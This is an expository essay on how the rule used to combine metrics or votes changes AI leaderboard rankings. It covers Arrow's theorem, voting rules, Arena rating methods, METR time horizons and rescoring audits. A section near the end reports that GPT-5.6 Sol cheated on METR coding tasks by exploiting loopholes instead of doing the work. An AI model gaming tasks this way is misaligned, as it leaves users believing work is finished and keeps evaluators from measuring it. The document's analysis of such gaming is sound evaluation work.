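Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings satisfies all five conditions. Pairwise majority can produce cycles, ranking by average place violates independence, and ranking by accuracy alone makes accuracy a dictator.

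The proof is short if there are only two metrics, say accuracy and speed, and neither has ties. Suppose A is more accurate than B, B is faster than A, and the rule puts A first. Suppose also that a third model, C, is worse than B on both metrics but still faster than A. The rule must put B above C, so it must also put A above C, even though A beats C only on accuracy. By independence, accuracy must then override speed whenever the two metrics disagree about A and C. Similar steps with other models extend this to every pair, so accuracy is a dictator. If the rule had put B first, the same argument would have made speed the dictator. A and B cannot tie, because A would still rank above C, accuracy would again decide every pair, and A would therefore rank above B.

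The argument assumes that C can rank anywhere on either metric. If real metrics never produce some of the combinations the argument uses, a rule may be able to satisfy the other four conditions.

### When the metrics fit together

Gordienko and colleagues look for such limits. They study three patterns, each of which guarantees that pairwise majority gives a coherent ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions. The first two guarantee this only if the number of metrics is odd.

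Rankings are *single-peaked* if the models can be placed in a line so that each metric has one best model and scores fall as you move away from it in either direction. For example, the models might be ordered from small to large, with speed best at the small end and accuracy best nearer the large end. If the metrics are ordered by the positions of their best models, the middle metric's best model beats any model to its left on a majority of metrics, because it wins on the middle metric and on all those whose best models are further right. It beats any model to its right for the same reason.

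With three models, rankings are single-peaked whenever one model never comes last. On formal logic each of the three comes last once, so the pattern fails. On human aging it holds:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 85.7% | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 83.4% | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.2% | 0.380 | 1.013 |

Each metric has a different winner, but the June version of GPT-4 is never last, and it beats each of the other two on two of the three metrics.

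Rankings are *group-separable* if any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks one whole group above the other. For example, some models may be both less accurate and slower than all the rest. The metrics don't have to agree about which group is better. Rankings are *distance-restricted* (to degree 1) if any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

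To see how common these patterns are, Gordienko and colleagues formed 83 sets of three to nine models from the 23 in HELM, leaving out one with incomplete results. Combining these with 42 sets of three to six metrics, across 57 subjects, gave 198,702 cases. Four of the six available metrics measure accuracy and differ only in how strictly the answer's format has to match. The other two measure time and length. Pairwise majority produced a coherent ranking in 93.65% of the cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same sizes.

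The average hides a large effect of the number of models:

| Models | Metrics | Coherent on HELM MMLU | Coherent if random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| 5 | 3 | 94.0% | 67.6% |
| 9 | 3 | 80.0% | 14.2% |
| 9 | 4 | 58.5% | 0.03% |

With three models, even random rankings are nearly always coherent, and 35 of the 83 sets have only three models. With nine models, rankings from the real metrics are coherent far more often than random ones, but they are still incoherent in a fifth of cases with three metrics and in about two fifths with four. These nine-model figures come from a single set, and public leaderboards often have dozens of models.

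### Which metrics get a vote

The choice of metrics matters just as much. With three metrics at a time, the results were:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Coherent majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The 99.94% is weak evidence that voting can reconcile accuracy with efficiency, because the four accuracy metrics are near-duplicates. If two out of three metrics rank the models identically, the majority ranking matches theirs regardless of the third, and roughly the same thing happens here.

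The 80.84% figure is a better test, and it is about what chance would give. For three metrics, random rankings are coherent 94.4% of the time with three models, 83.0% with four and 67.6% with five. Averaged over the sizes of the 83 model sets, the chance rate is between 80% and 83%. So when one accuracy metric was combined with time and length, the rankings were coherent about as often as random ones. Accuracy metrics outnumber efficiency metrics in 32 of the 42 metric sets, which explains much of the high overall figure.

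Even when majority voting produces a coherent ranking, the winner can depend on how many votes each criterion gets. In the human aging example, the June version of GPT-4 wins when each metric gets one vote, the November version wins when accuracy gets three votes out of five, and GPT-3.5 wins when time gets three. Gordienko and colleagues suggest repeating a metric to give it more weight. Someone who adds a second and third accuracy metric for completeness also gives accuracy more weight, perhaps without noticing.

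They found less structure outside HELM. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, they compared seven standard classifiers on accuracy, training time and test time. Pairwise majority gave a coherent ranking on 40 of 80 datasets, but only 4 of those fitted any of the three patterns. On another 21, one classifier beat all the others, but there was a cycle among the rest.

This matters because many users need a winner rather than a full ranking. The procedure that Gordienko and colleagues recommend takes advantage of it:

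1. Turn each metric into a ranking and check for the three patterns. If one of them holds, use pairwise majority.
2. If none holds, compute the majorities anyway and see whether they form a coherent ranking.
3. If they don't, look for a model that beats every other.
4. If there isn't one, make a shortlist of the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Then choose from it by whatever matters most in the application, such as accuracy.

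On 18 of the remaining 19 OpenML datasets, the last step left fewer than seven classifiers. The procedure also tests for noise by resampling the questions. In the HELM cases where accuracy, time and length gave a coherent ranking, the winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of resamples, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%.

### Diversity against stability

Metrics that agree are easy to combine by voting, but each adds little to the others. Zhang and Hardt measure this tradeoff in 18 multi-task benchmarks. They define *diversity* as one minus Kendall's W, so it is higher when the tasks rank models more differently. *Sensitivity* is the most they could shift the final ranking by making changes that should not matter.

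For the 11 benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt tested how much the ranking changes when weaker models are added. They first ranked the top 20% of models among themselves, then searched the other 80% for the additions that changed this ranking most. In more than half of these benchmarks, some model moved at least half the length of the ranking.

The other seven benchmarks average each model's scores, and adding new models can't change those averages. These benchmarks were tested instead by replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the differences between models on that task but, on average, keeps their order. More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.96 between diversity and the share of model pairs that changed order. For the win-rate benchmarks, the correlation was 0.61.

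| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs that changed order |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% |

Half of the trade-off between diversity and stability is true by definition. If the models rank in the same order on every task, reweighting the tasks or adding a new model can't change that order. The empirical finding is that the diverse benchmarks were all unstable.

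The changes to the averaged benchmarks may not be as irrelevant as Zhang and Hardt suggest. Randomizing most of a task's answers has the same effect on an average as cutting the task's weight, and their main test lets the weights differ by a factor of 100 or more. Few people would expect a ranking to stay the same under such different weights. In a milder, more informative version, they kept at least half of the answers in every task, so the weights differed by a factor of two at most. Even then, 13% of pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard changed order, and one model moved 45% of the length of the ranking.

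### Eight voting rules

Pairwise majority and average places are only two of many ways to count votes. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, offer evaluators eight:

| Rule | What decides a model's place |
|---|---|
| Plurality | How many tasks it comes first on |
| Borda | Points for each place, in equal steps |
| Dowdall | 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on |
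| Threshold | How rarely it comes last, with ties broken by the next-worst places |
| Baldwin | How long it survives as the lowest Borda score drops out each round |
| Condorcet | Whether it beats every other model by majority |
| Copeland | Majority wins minus majority losses |
| Minimax | How small its worst majority defeat is |

These rules can give very different results. Suppose three models finish in the order E-F-G on four tasks, G-F-E on three and F-G-E on two. E wins under plurality with four first places, but it comes last under the threshold rule because it has five last places. F has the fewest first places, but it wins under Borda and beats each of the other two on a majority of tasks.

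Rofin and colleagues used five of the rules to re-rank the 30 systems on GLUE and the 22 on SuperGLUE, two older language benchmarks. On GLUE, all five rules put the same system first as the average did. On SuperGLUE, the system with the best average did not come first under Copeland, plurality or Dowdall. The human baseline on GLUE rose by up to 13 places. It came second under plurality and Dowdall because people had the best score on several tasks.

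The paper also reports surprisingly low values of Kendall's tau, such as 0.41 between Borda and the average on GLUE. That value is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results, because the two rankings have the same top seven and the same bottom seven. A tau of 0.41 would require the 16 systems in between to be in almost exactly reversed order. The agreement at the top is probably more reliable than the tau values.

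Each rule has its own weaknesses. Plurality left 25 of the 30 GLUE systems tied with others. To test independence, Rofin and colleagues started with two random systems and added the rest one at a time. The order changed about eight times under Borda, fewer than three times under Copeland, and never under the average.

However, an average is easier to manipulate than a win rate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many MMLU subjects a developer would have to include in a model's training data to bring it to first place. The median over 22 models is 16 of the 57 subjects if the leaderboard averages scores, and 44.5 if it uses win rates. A huge gain in one subject can raise an average a lot, but under win rates it can add at most one win over each rival in that subject. The choice of voting rule, like the choice of model, therefore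 depends on the criterion used to judge it.

### Adding scores instead of counting votes

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. The economist Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility can disappear if the rule also uses the size of the differences between options and can compare them across voters, as Okasha explains in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011). If all scores are on a common scale, evaluators can add them. Ranking models by their totals never produces a cycle, and adding a new model doesn't change the other models' totals.

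This works for the formal logic example. Suppose a buyer doesn't care about answer length and would give up $a$ points of accuracy to save one second. The totals are

$$\text{GPT-4: } 65-0.49a, \qquad \text{Qwen1.5: } 49-0.32a, \qquad \text{GPT-3.5: } 40-0.41a.$$

GPT-4 comes first if $a$ is below about 94, meaning that the buyer wouldn't give up more than 9.4 points of accuracy to save a tenth of a second. Above that, Qwen1.5 comes first. GPT-3.5 never comes first, because Qwen1.5 is both more accurate and faster. There is no longer a cycle, but the winner depends on $a$, which the buyer can't determine by measuring the models.

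Multiplying scores instead of adding them removes the need for a common unit. For example, dividing accuracy by time gives the same order whether time is in seconds or hours. *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (Okasha, 2015) makes the more general point that if each criterion has a true zero, people can compare percentage gains on one with percentage losses on another, which is enough to escape Arrow's impossibility result. But the ranking still depends on the weights, which are now exponents. Accuracy divided by time puts Qwen1.5 first, while accuracy squared divided by time puts GPT-4 first.

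Two tests can both report percentages and still differ in scale. If scores range from 20% to 90% on one and from 80% to 85% on the other, the first will largely determine how models rank on the average. Zhang and Hardt add that a point may be much easier to gain on one task than on another, so a plain average rewards progress on the easier task more.

### The same problem in choosing scientific theories

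Philosophers of science have had a similar debate about choosing between theories. In 1977 Thomas Kuhn listed five criteria that scientists share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that there is no single algorithm for combining them, because two scientists can weight them differently and both be rational.

Kuhn's difficulty was that there are too many acceptable algorithms for choosing between theories. Okasha noticed that Arrow's theorem may pose a much worse problem. If the criteria only rank the theories, and Arrow's conditions are reasonable for science, then no algorithm is acceptable when there are three or more theories.

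One way out is to accept a dictator, meaning a criterion that overrides all the others. A strict empiricist could rank theories by how well they fit the data and use simplicity only to break ties. Okasha objects that data contain noise, so the theory that fits best isn't always the best theory. A leaderboard that sorts by accuracy and uses price only to break ties has the same defect, because one more correct answer would outweigh any difference in price.

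Michael Morreau replied that the unrestricted domain condition makes no sense for theories. If Copernicus's theory is simpler than Ptolemy's, it is necessarily simpler, so a rule needn't handle the reverse order. Okasha (2015) accepted this but noted that Arrow's other conditions can still conflict even when many combinations of rankings are impossible. The economist John Weymark then examined the case of two criteria without ties, where one ranking is fixed and the other can vary. He found that an acceptable rule exists, but that in any group of three theories, a single criterion decides the order of at least one pair.

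Okasha prefers Sen's solution, which is to use comparable numerical scores instead of ranks. Bayesian statisticians, for example, multiply a theory's prior probability by the probability it gives to the evidence. Stegenga, in a reply also titled *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argues that criteria are rarely comparable enough for this, and Okasha agrees that it works only in some cases. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes a compromise in which all the criteria use the same qualitative grades. Evaluators could grade AI models this way on accuracy and price, but they would have to decide what accuracy and what price count as "good", which is another way of setting weights.

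Most benchmark results are already numbers, so AI evaluators usually face a problem closer to Kuhn's than to Arrow's. They have many coherent ways to combine the metrics, which differ in how much accuracy they trade for speed, a lower price or anything else.

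## Public leaderboards rescored under other rules

Researchers can test how much a leaderboard's ranking depends on its criterion by keeping the models' answers, or people's votes on those answers, and changing only the rule used to rank the models.

### From votes to ratings

Arena's users write their own prompts and vote for one of two answers or for a tie. Nobody gives an answer a mark, so Arena has to infer the ranking from wins and losses. It adopted the *Bradley-Terry model* for this in December 2023, according to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published it in 1952. Each AI model gets a rating $r$, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

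$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_B-r_A)/400}}.$$

On Arena, two models with equal ratings have an even chance of winning a vote between them, and a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Gemini 4 Argon led Claude Opus 5.5 by 18 points in October 2026, which means it would win about 52.6% of the votes between them.

Bradley-Terry uses the ratings that make the actual votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% of its votes against C. Each result gives odds of 1.5 to 1. Bradley-Terry multiplies these, so it predicts that A will beat C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. It can therefore rank two models that nobody has compared, provided that other comparisons connect them. But it assumes that one rating per model is enough for all users and prompts. If A wins only half of its votes against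 C, no set of ratings fits all three pairs, and the fitted ratings are a compromise.

With the fitted ratings, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair of models meets equally often, the ratings therefore rank the models in the same order as win rates do, and adding a new model can reverse the order of two older ones, as it can under win rates. If some models face weaker opponents than others, the ratings correct for that.

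### Four methods, one set of votes

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, compared Bradley-Terry with three other rating methods on the same votes.

*Elo*, which comes from chess and was Arena's method before Bradley-Terry, updates the ratings after every match. A model's rating changes by $k(S-p)$, where $S$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 1/2 for a tie, $p$ is the model's chance of winning according to the old ratings, and $k$ is a chosen constant. With $k=32$, a model that is 400 points ahead gains about 3 points for a win and loses about 29 for a defeat. The result depends on the order of the matches, which makes sense for chess players because they improve and decline. But AI models don't change between releases, as Daynauth told Michigan Engineering.

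*Glicko* also gives each rating an uncertainty that shrinks as the model plays more matches. In the *Markov chain* method, simulated walkers repeatedly pick a match at random and usually move to its winner. A model's score is the share of walkers that end up at that model.

Daynauth and colleagues ran all four methods on 244,978 Arena match-ups between 57 models. The correlation between two methods' rankings, where 1 means identical, ranged from 0.74 for Elo and the Markov chain to 0.94 for Elo and Bradley-Terry. Arena's switch from Elo to Bradley-Terry was therefore between the two methods that agreed most. On a smaller set of 2,858 match-ups between 11 models, the correlations were 0.89 to 0.99. Each model in that set had between 501 and 529 matches, while models on Arena had between 954 and 30,416. Most of the disagreement between methods seems to come from such uneven numbers of matches.

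They used two tests to decide which method was best. The first measured how often a method ranked three models in the order A, B, C when A had won most of its votes against B, and B had won most of its votes against C. The second measured how well ratings based on three quarters of the votes predicted wins in the remaining quarter.

| Method | Triples in the right order (Arena) | Prediction score (1 is perfect) |
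|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77% | 0.82 |
| Elo | 68% | 0.90 |
| Glicko | 57% | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 0.77 |

Bradley-Terry does best on one test and Elo on the other. Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large leaderboards with uneven schedules. They advise against Elo, despite its good predictions, because it is unstable. Even when they averaged Elo over 10,000 random orderings of the smaller set of matches, two such runs gave different answers about which of two models ranked higher.

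They attribute Bradley-Terry's weaker predictions to its overrating of models that win most of their matches, such as GPT-4 Turbo, with 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. This is surprising, because Bradley-Terry reproduces each model's total wins in the votes it is fitted to, and the random quarter of votes used to test it should look much like the rest. The treatment of ties may be responsible, in which case the prediction scores partly reflect how each method counts ties.

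### Leads that depend on a few votes

A leaderboard's rules must also specify which votes count. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the leader. Trying every set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most, and refitted the Bradley-Terry ratings to check that the order had changed.

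Removing just two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes changed which model ranked first, moving the November 2023 version of GPT-4 ahead of the January 2024 version. Both votes were defeats of the November version by much weaker models, which ranked 43rd and 45th. (One passage of the paper has the two versions the other way round, but removing defeats can only help the model that lost.) An AI judge also found the two votes untypical of what users would prefer. Leaving out votes that look careless and counting every vote are both defensible rules, but here they produce different winners.

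But the two leaders were successive versions of the same model and nearly tied, so the case is weak evidence about models that are further apart. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes (about 575), the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On the other eight datasets they tested, it stayed the same every time. Arena also publishes more cautious ranks, which treat models as tied if their confidence intervals overlap. Under that rule, they had to remove 29 votes instead of two to change the leader.

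The problem also occurs outside AI. In a record of 109,892 professional basketball games, removing 17 games was enough to swap the top two teams in the ranking.

MT-bench, where experts voted on answers to 80 carefully designed questions, was the most robust of the AI leaderboards. Changing its top model, GPT-4, required removing 92 of the leaderboard's 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues attribute this robustness to the experts and the questions. However, MT-bench had only six models, and GPT-4 led its nearest rival by a wider gap than the top models on the other leaderboards did. Huang and colleagues also found that leads are harder to overturn when the ratings are further apart, so this gap may explain much of the difference.

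### One ranking for 116 languages

A much larger change is to give each group of voters its own ranking. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 89,193 decisive Arena votes and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages. Besides one global ranking, it fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking for every language, language family, type of task and combination of language and task that had at least 50 votes, which gave 389 rankings.

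The differences look large, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. Grok-4 was third in the global ranking but last of the 52 models among people who wrote in Afro-Asiatic languages, such as Arabic and Hausa. In the rankings for language families, the five leading models were, on average, 5 to 14 places away from their global positions. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the global ranking mixes groups whose preferences are consistent within each group but conflict between groups. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask which model is best overall.

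They report that 72.28% of the decisive votes cancel out (the abstract says nearly two-thirds). Two votes cancel if they compare the same two models and favor different ones. If A beats B by 64 votes to 36, then 72 of the 100 votes cancel, so the figure means that the more popular model in a pair won about 64% of the votes on average. This could happen because groups of voters have opposite tastes, or because all voters slightly prefer the same model but sometimes vote for the other when it happens to give a better answer. If everyone had voted at random, about 90% of the votes or more would have cancelled, so the voters agreed a good deal more than chance would predict.

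The paper also claims that even the top 50 models are statistically indistinguishable, because none would beat another more than 53% of the time. It bases this on a gap of about 50 points between first and fiftieth place on Arena's website in May. The 53% comes from a formula that uses $e$ where Arena's scale uses 10. With 10, a 50-point gap means the higher-ranked model wins 57% of the time. In the study's own global ranking, first and fiftieth place are 268 points apart, so the first model would win about 82% of the time. A win rate close to 50% also doesn't make two models statistically indistinguishable, since a few hundred votes are enough to tell 57% from an even chance.

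Moondra and colleagues also argue that ratings are spread much more widely in the rankings for single languages than in the global one, which they take as a sign that speakers of the same language agree with each other. Small samples would produce the same pattern. In a group of 50 votes, each of the 52 models appears about twice on average, and a model that wins or loses both times gets an extreme rating even if the voters chose at random. Grok-4 was one of the last of the 52 models to come out, so its last place may rest on very few votes. Some rankings have hardly any evidence behind them. In Italian votes on creative writing, for example, Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 beat an experimental Amazon model. Nobody had compared a model from one pair with a model from the other, but the fitted ranking still put all four in order.

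The obvious check is whether the ratings of random groups the same size as the language groups spread as widely. The paper's random groups have a smaller spread than the language groups, but it doesn't report the size of the random groups. If they were larger than the language groups, the comparison is unfair.

Moondra and colleagues also measured how well each ranking fits, but they tested it on the votes they had used to make it, as they acknowledge for the global ranking. A ranking made from 50 votes can match those votes closely and still predict the next 50 badly.

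Their most striking result is that five rankings "cover" more than 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covers 21%. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the actual winner a high enough chance, about 65% in this case, and a set of rankings covers a vote if at least one of its members does. This measure doesn't penalize a ranking for being confidently wrong. If one ranking gave the favorite in every pair a 99% chance, and a second did the same with the models in reverse order, the two together would cover every vote. Five confident rankings that had nothing to do with the voters would each be right about half the time, so together they would cover $1-(1/2)^5$, or about 97%, of the votes, which is no worse than what the study found.

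The same rule makes the global ranking look worse than it is. Many of the models are close, and Arena matches models with similar ratings, so an accurate forecast is often about 55%, which can never cover a vote. One set of five rankings that the paper lists is for Thai, Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian questions that need specialist knowledge. These are unlikely to reflect the five main tastes of Arena's users.

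The study estimates that a company offering six models could satisfy about 39% of voters by choosing them well, against 21% by offering the top six of the global ranking. This estimate relies on the same small-group rankings, but part of the gap probably exists because three of the global top six were versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and people who dislike one version are unlikely to like another.

Language may still affect the rankings. In the multilingual test *INCLUDE-2.0*, the overall winner clearly lost in a few languages, and Arena's votes may contain real differences of the same kind. Measuring them would require fitting the rankings on some of the votes, testing them on others, and comparing language groups with random groups of equal size. It would also help to know who cast each vote. The data don't identify voters, and 50 votes in Hungarian may come from a handful of people.

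### When a model cheats

Automatic tests also need conventions, though they avoid the disagreements between voters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

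When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. Cheating here means that the model breaks the rules of a task or exploits a loophole instead of doing the work. The time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts, as R&D World reported:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
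|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

Under METR's usual rule, Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, Sol's time horizon is more than twenty times as long, although a fair comparison would have to count the other models' cheating attempts the same way. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

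The right rule depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who wants the work done should count cheating as failure, because it leaves the work undone. The choice is harder for someone who wants to know what Sol is capable of. Sol might have been able to complete some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, so 11.3 hours is probably too low, and 270 hours is too high if it couldn't have completed all of them. Discarding the attempts would be a good compromise if Sol had cheated on a random selection of tasks, but it removed the data for several of the longest ones, which is why the interval is so wide.

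### Half the time or four times out of five

METR's choice of 50% is a convention as well. It also calculates an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. Two models from late 2025 change places between the two measures:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |

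This can happen because success rates fall as tasks get longer, faster for some models than for others. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's success rate, with task length on a logarithmic scale. The curves through the table's numbers cross at about 46 minutes, where both models succeed roughly three quarters of the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is more reliable on shorter tasks, and Opus 4.5 is more reliable on longer ones. So the choice between a 50% and an 80% success threshold decides which model ranks higher, as the share of dangerous questions did for models A and B.

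However, the data can't establish that these two models change places. METR's range for the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The range for Opus 4.5 is 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, because the tests contained too few long tasks to find its limit. These ranges overlap widely, and 27 minutes is very close to 32. The two curves may well cross, but they might also be almost identical, or one model might be slightly better at every task length.

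### The same model in a different harness

The choice of run mode made a huge difference to o4-mini's score on tau2-bench, but the harness doesn't matter as much everywhere. METR (2026) also compared its own fairly simple harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into. In tests with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, neither agent did better than METR's default harness, although many people had assumed that these products would give the companies' models much longer time horizons.

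These results are compatible. A harness makes a large difference if it gives a model something it lacks, such as a necessary tool or extra information about the task. Once a model can read files, run programs and see the results, further refinements may add little. This is encouraging for comparisons between well-equipped models, but METR tested only two models and one kind of work. A harness could also help one model more than another. A leaderboard's operators would then have to choose between running all models in the same harness, which compares them under equal conditions, and running each in the harness that suits it best, which compares what a customer would get.

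### Wrong answers and no answers

None of METR's three rules treats cheating as worse than an honest failure. But cheating can be much worse for a user who believes that a task is finished when it isn't. The same issue arises in knowledge tests that let a model say it doesn't know the answer.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. One always answers, and the other answers only when it is fairly sure:

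| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Cautious model | 55 | 10 | 35 |

The usual accuracy score counts only right answers, so the guesser wins by 60 to 55. If each wrong answer loses one point, the cautious model wins by 45 to 20. With a penalty of $c$ points for each wrong answer, the guesser scores $60-40c$ and the cautious model scores $55-10c$, so the cautious model is ahead whenever $c$ is greater than 1/6. A patient asking about a drug dose would set $c$ far higher than that, while someone collecting ideas for a pub quiz might set it at zero.

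The penalty $c$ also affects how developers train their models. A model that is right with probability $p$ gains $p-c(1-p)$ points on average by answering and nothing by declining, so it should answer only if $p$ is greater than $c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of 1 it should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3 when it is more than 75% sure. With no penalty it should always answer. A developer who wants to rank higher on a leaderboard that reports only accuracy therefore has a reason to teach its model to guess, even if most users would prefer a model that admits when it doesn't know.

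If one model has more right answers and fewer wrong ones than another, it ranks higher for every value of the penalty $c$. This is always true of the model with more right answers when neither model declines to answer. The penalty can change the order only if one model has both more right answers and more wrong ones than the other. An evaluator who publishes both counts lets readers apply their own penalty.

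### An audit with fixed predictions

Most of these studies change one rule on one leaderboard. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, made a systematic audit. They stored the predictions of each system and then changed one scoring choice at a time, such as the scoring formula, the version of the answer key, or the level of confidence at which a prediction counts. (They also changed the output format and the language of the prompt, but for these the model has to answer again, so its predictions don't stay the same.)

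The main part of the audit concerns systems that read a document and list the relations it mentions, such as who was born where. Lu and colleagues made 57 checks on 21 pairs of systems and found 13 changes of order. Ten of these came from using a confidence threshold of 0.5 for every system instead of each system's usual threshold. This lowers the results of one family of systems by 47 to 61 points, because their confidence scores are not probabilities and 0.5 has no special meaning. Few evaluators who knew this would consider the common threshold a reasonable criterion. The other three changes of order came from the answer key, and none came from the scoring formula.

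One of the three involves the gap between how well a system finds relations within a sentence and how well it finds relations that span several sentences. Researchers often report this gap as a sign of ability. Under the original answer key, the gap was 3.1 points larger for the system ATLOP than for P3M (interval 1.7 to 4.6). Under a revised key, which added many correct relations that the original annotators had missed, the difference was −0.5 points (interval −1.9 to 0.9). The revision therefore removed a clear difference without establishing one in the opposite direction.

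Lu and colleagues also rescored three published claims that one system is better than another. One claim survived, with about a third of the original lead. They could not reproduce another on their documents, even with the original key. The third claim gave DREEAM a lead of 0.33 points over ATLOP, but the revised key put it 2.15 points behind. DREEAM's original predictions came from a system trained on the flawed annotations. When Lu and colleagues retrained both systems on revised data, DREEAM led by 0.48 points under the same key, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.88.

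The audit includes a simple guarantee. If A leads B by more than the two scores' changes under a new rule added together, the order can't change. If the rule moves A's score by 2 points and B's by 3, for example, any lead of more than 5 points is safe. Changes of order should therefore be common among close rivals and rare elsewhere, and checks on other tasks fit this pattern:

| Task | Systems | Change of rule | Pairs that changed order |
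|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between names in a sentence | 45 | Corrected answer key | 88 of 990 |
| German-English translation | 16 | Another formula based on matching text | 3 of 120 |
| German-English translation | 16 | A formula based on similar meaning | 10 of 120 |
| Programming | 3 | Stricter tests | None |

The 88 changes of order in the first row leave 902 pairs unchanged, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.82. Nearly half of the 88 were between systems within half a point of each other. In the programming tests, scores fell, for example from 79.4% to 65.6% on one benchmark, but the order of the three models stayed the same. A check of document search also found no changes of order. The output format had the largest effect on scores. For code, it changed the pass rate by up to 84 percentage points, presumably because a program that expects plain code can't run code with formatting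 around it.

Most of these are specialized systems rather than chatbots. For the relation task, Lu and colleagues trained their own copies of several systems because the published versions scored 3.6 to 10 points below their reported results. They fixed their analysis plan in advance but amended it 147 times, and they describe their search for changes in ranking as exploratory. The 13 cases also share systems and rules, so they are not independent.

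As a remedy, they propose averaging each system's results over several reasonable rules and declaring a tie whenever the difference is within the margin of error. On two sets of translation systems, this method agreed with human judges about as well as the best single formula, and it declared ties for all 14 pairs whose order depended on the formula. But by their own count, 66% of the declared ties in one set and 88% in the other were false, although single formulas did about as badly. On the relation task, where the rule mattered most, the method declared a tie in only 3 of the 13 cases.

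## Scores on the evaluation set and accuracy after the data change

Changing how a leaderboard is scored doesn't change its questions, but most people who consult one want to know how a model will do on new inputs. At least three criteria are therefore relevant: the score on the evaluation set, accuracy on fresh data of the same kind (such as next year's questions from the same exam board), and accuracy under distribution shift (such as on scans from a hospital whose machines the developers never saw). A model can rank first on one of these and lower on the others.

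### Leading on the test set alone

*Contamination* means that a model's training data included some of the test's questions and answers. Suppose one model can answer 74% of questions of a certain kind and another can answer 70%, but the weaker one saw 200 of a test's 1,000 questions during training and memorized the answers. It gets those 200 right and 70% of the other 800, so it scores 76% and ranks above the stronger model, even though it would score 70% to the stronger model's 74% on new questions of the same kind.

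Developers can also *overfit* to a test without training on it, by trying many versions of a model and keeping the one with the best score. If 100 versions can each answer 70% of questions, luck alone spreads their scores on a 1,000-question test, and the best of 100 independent scores would average about 73.6%. On fresh questions, the winner falls back to 70%. (Versions of one model share many of their mistakes, so the real bonus is usually smaller.)

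In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the Arena leaderboard let companies test several variants of a model privately and publish only the best one's score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its release of Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta on Arena. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use it.

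The two sides also disagree about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a bonus of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants, and estimates the bonus at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports LMArena's estimate. After 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would be rated about 14 points too high on average.

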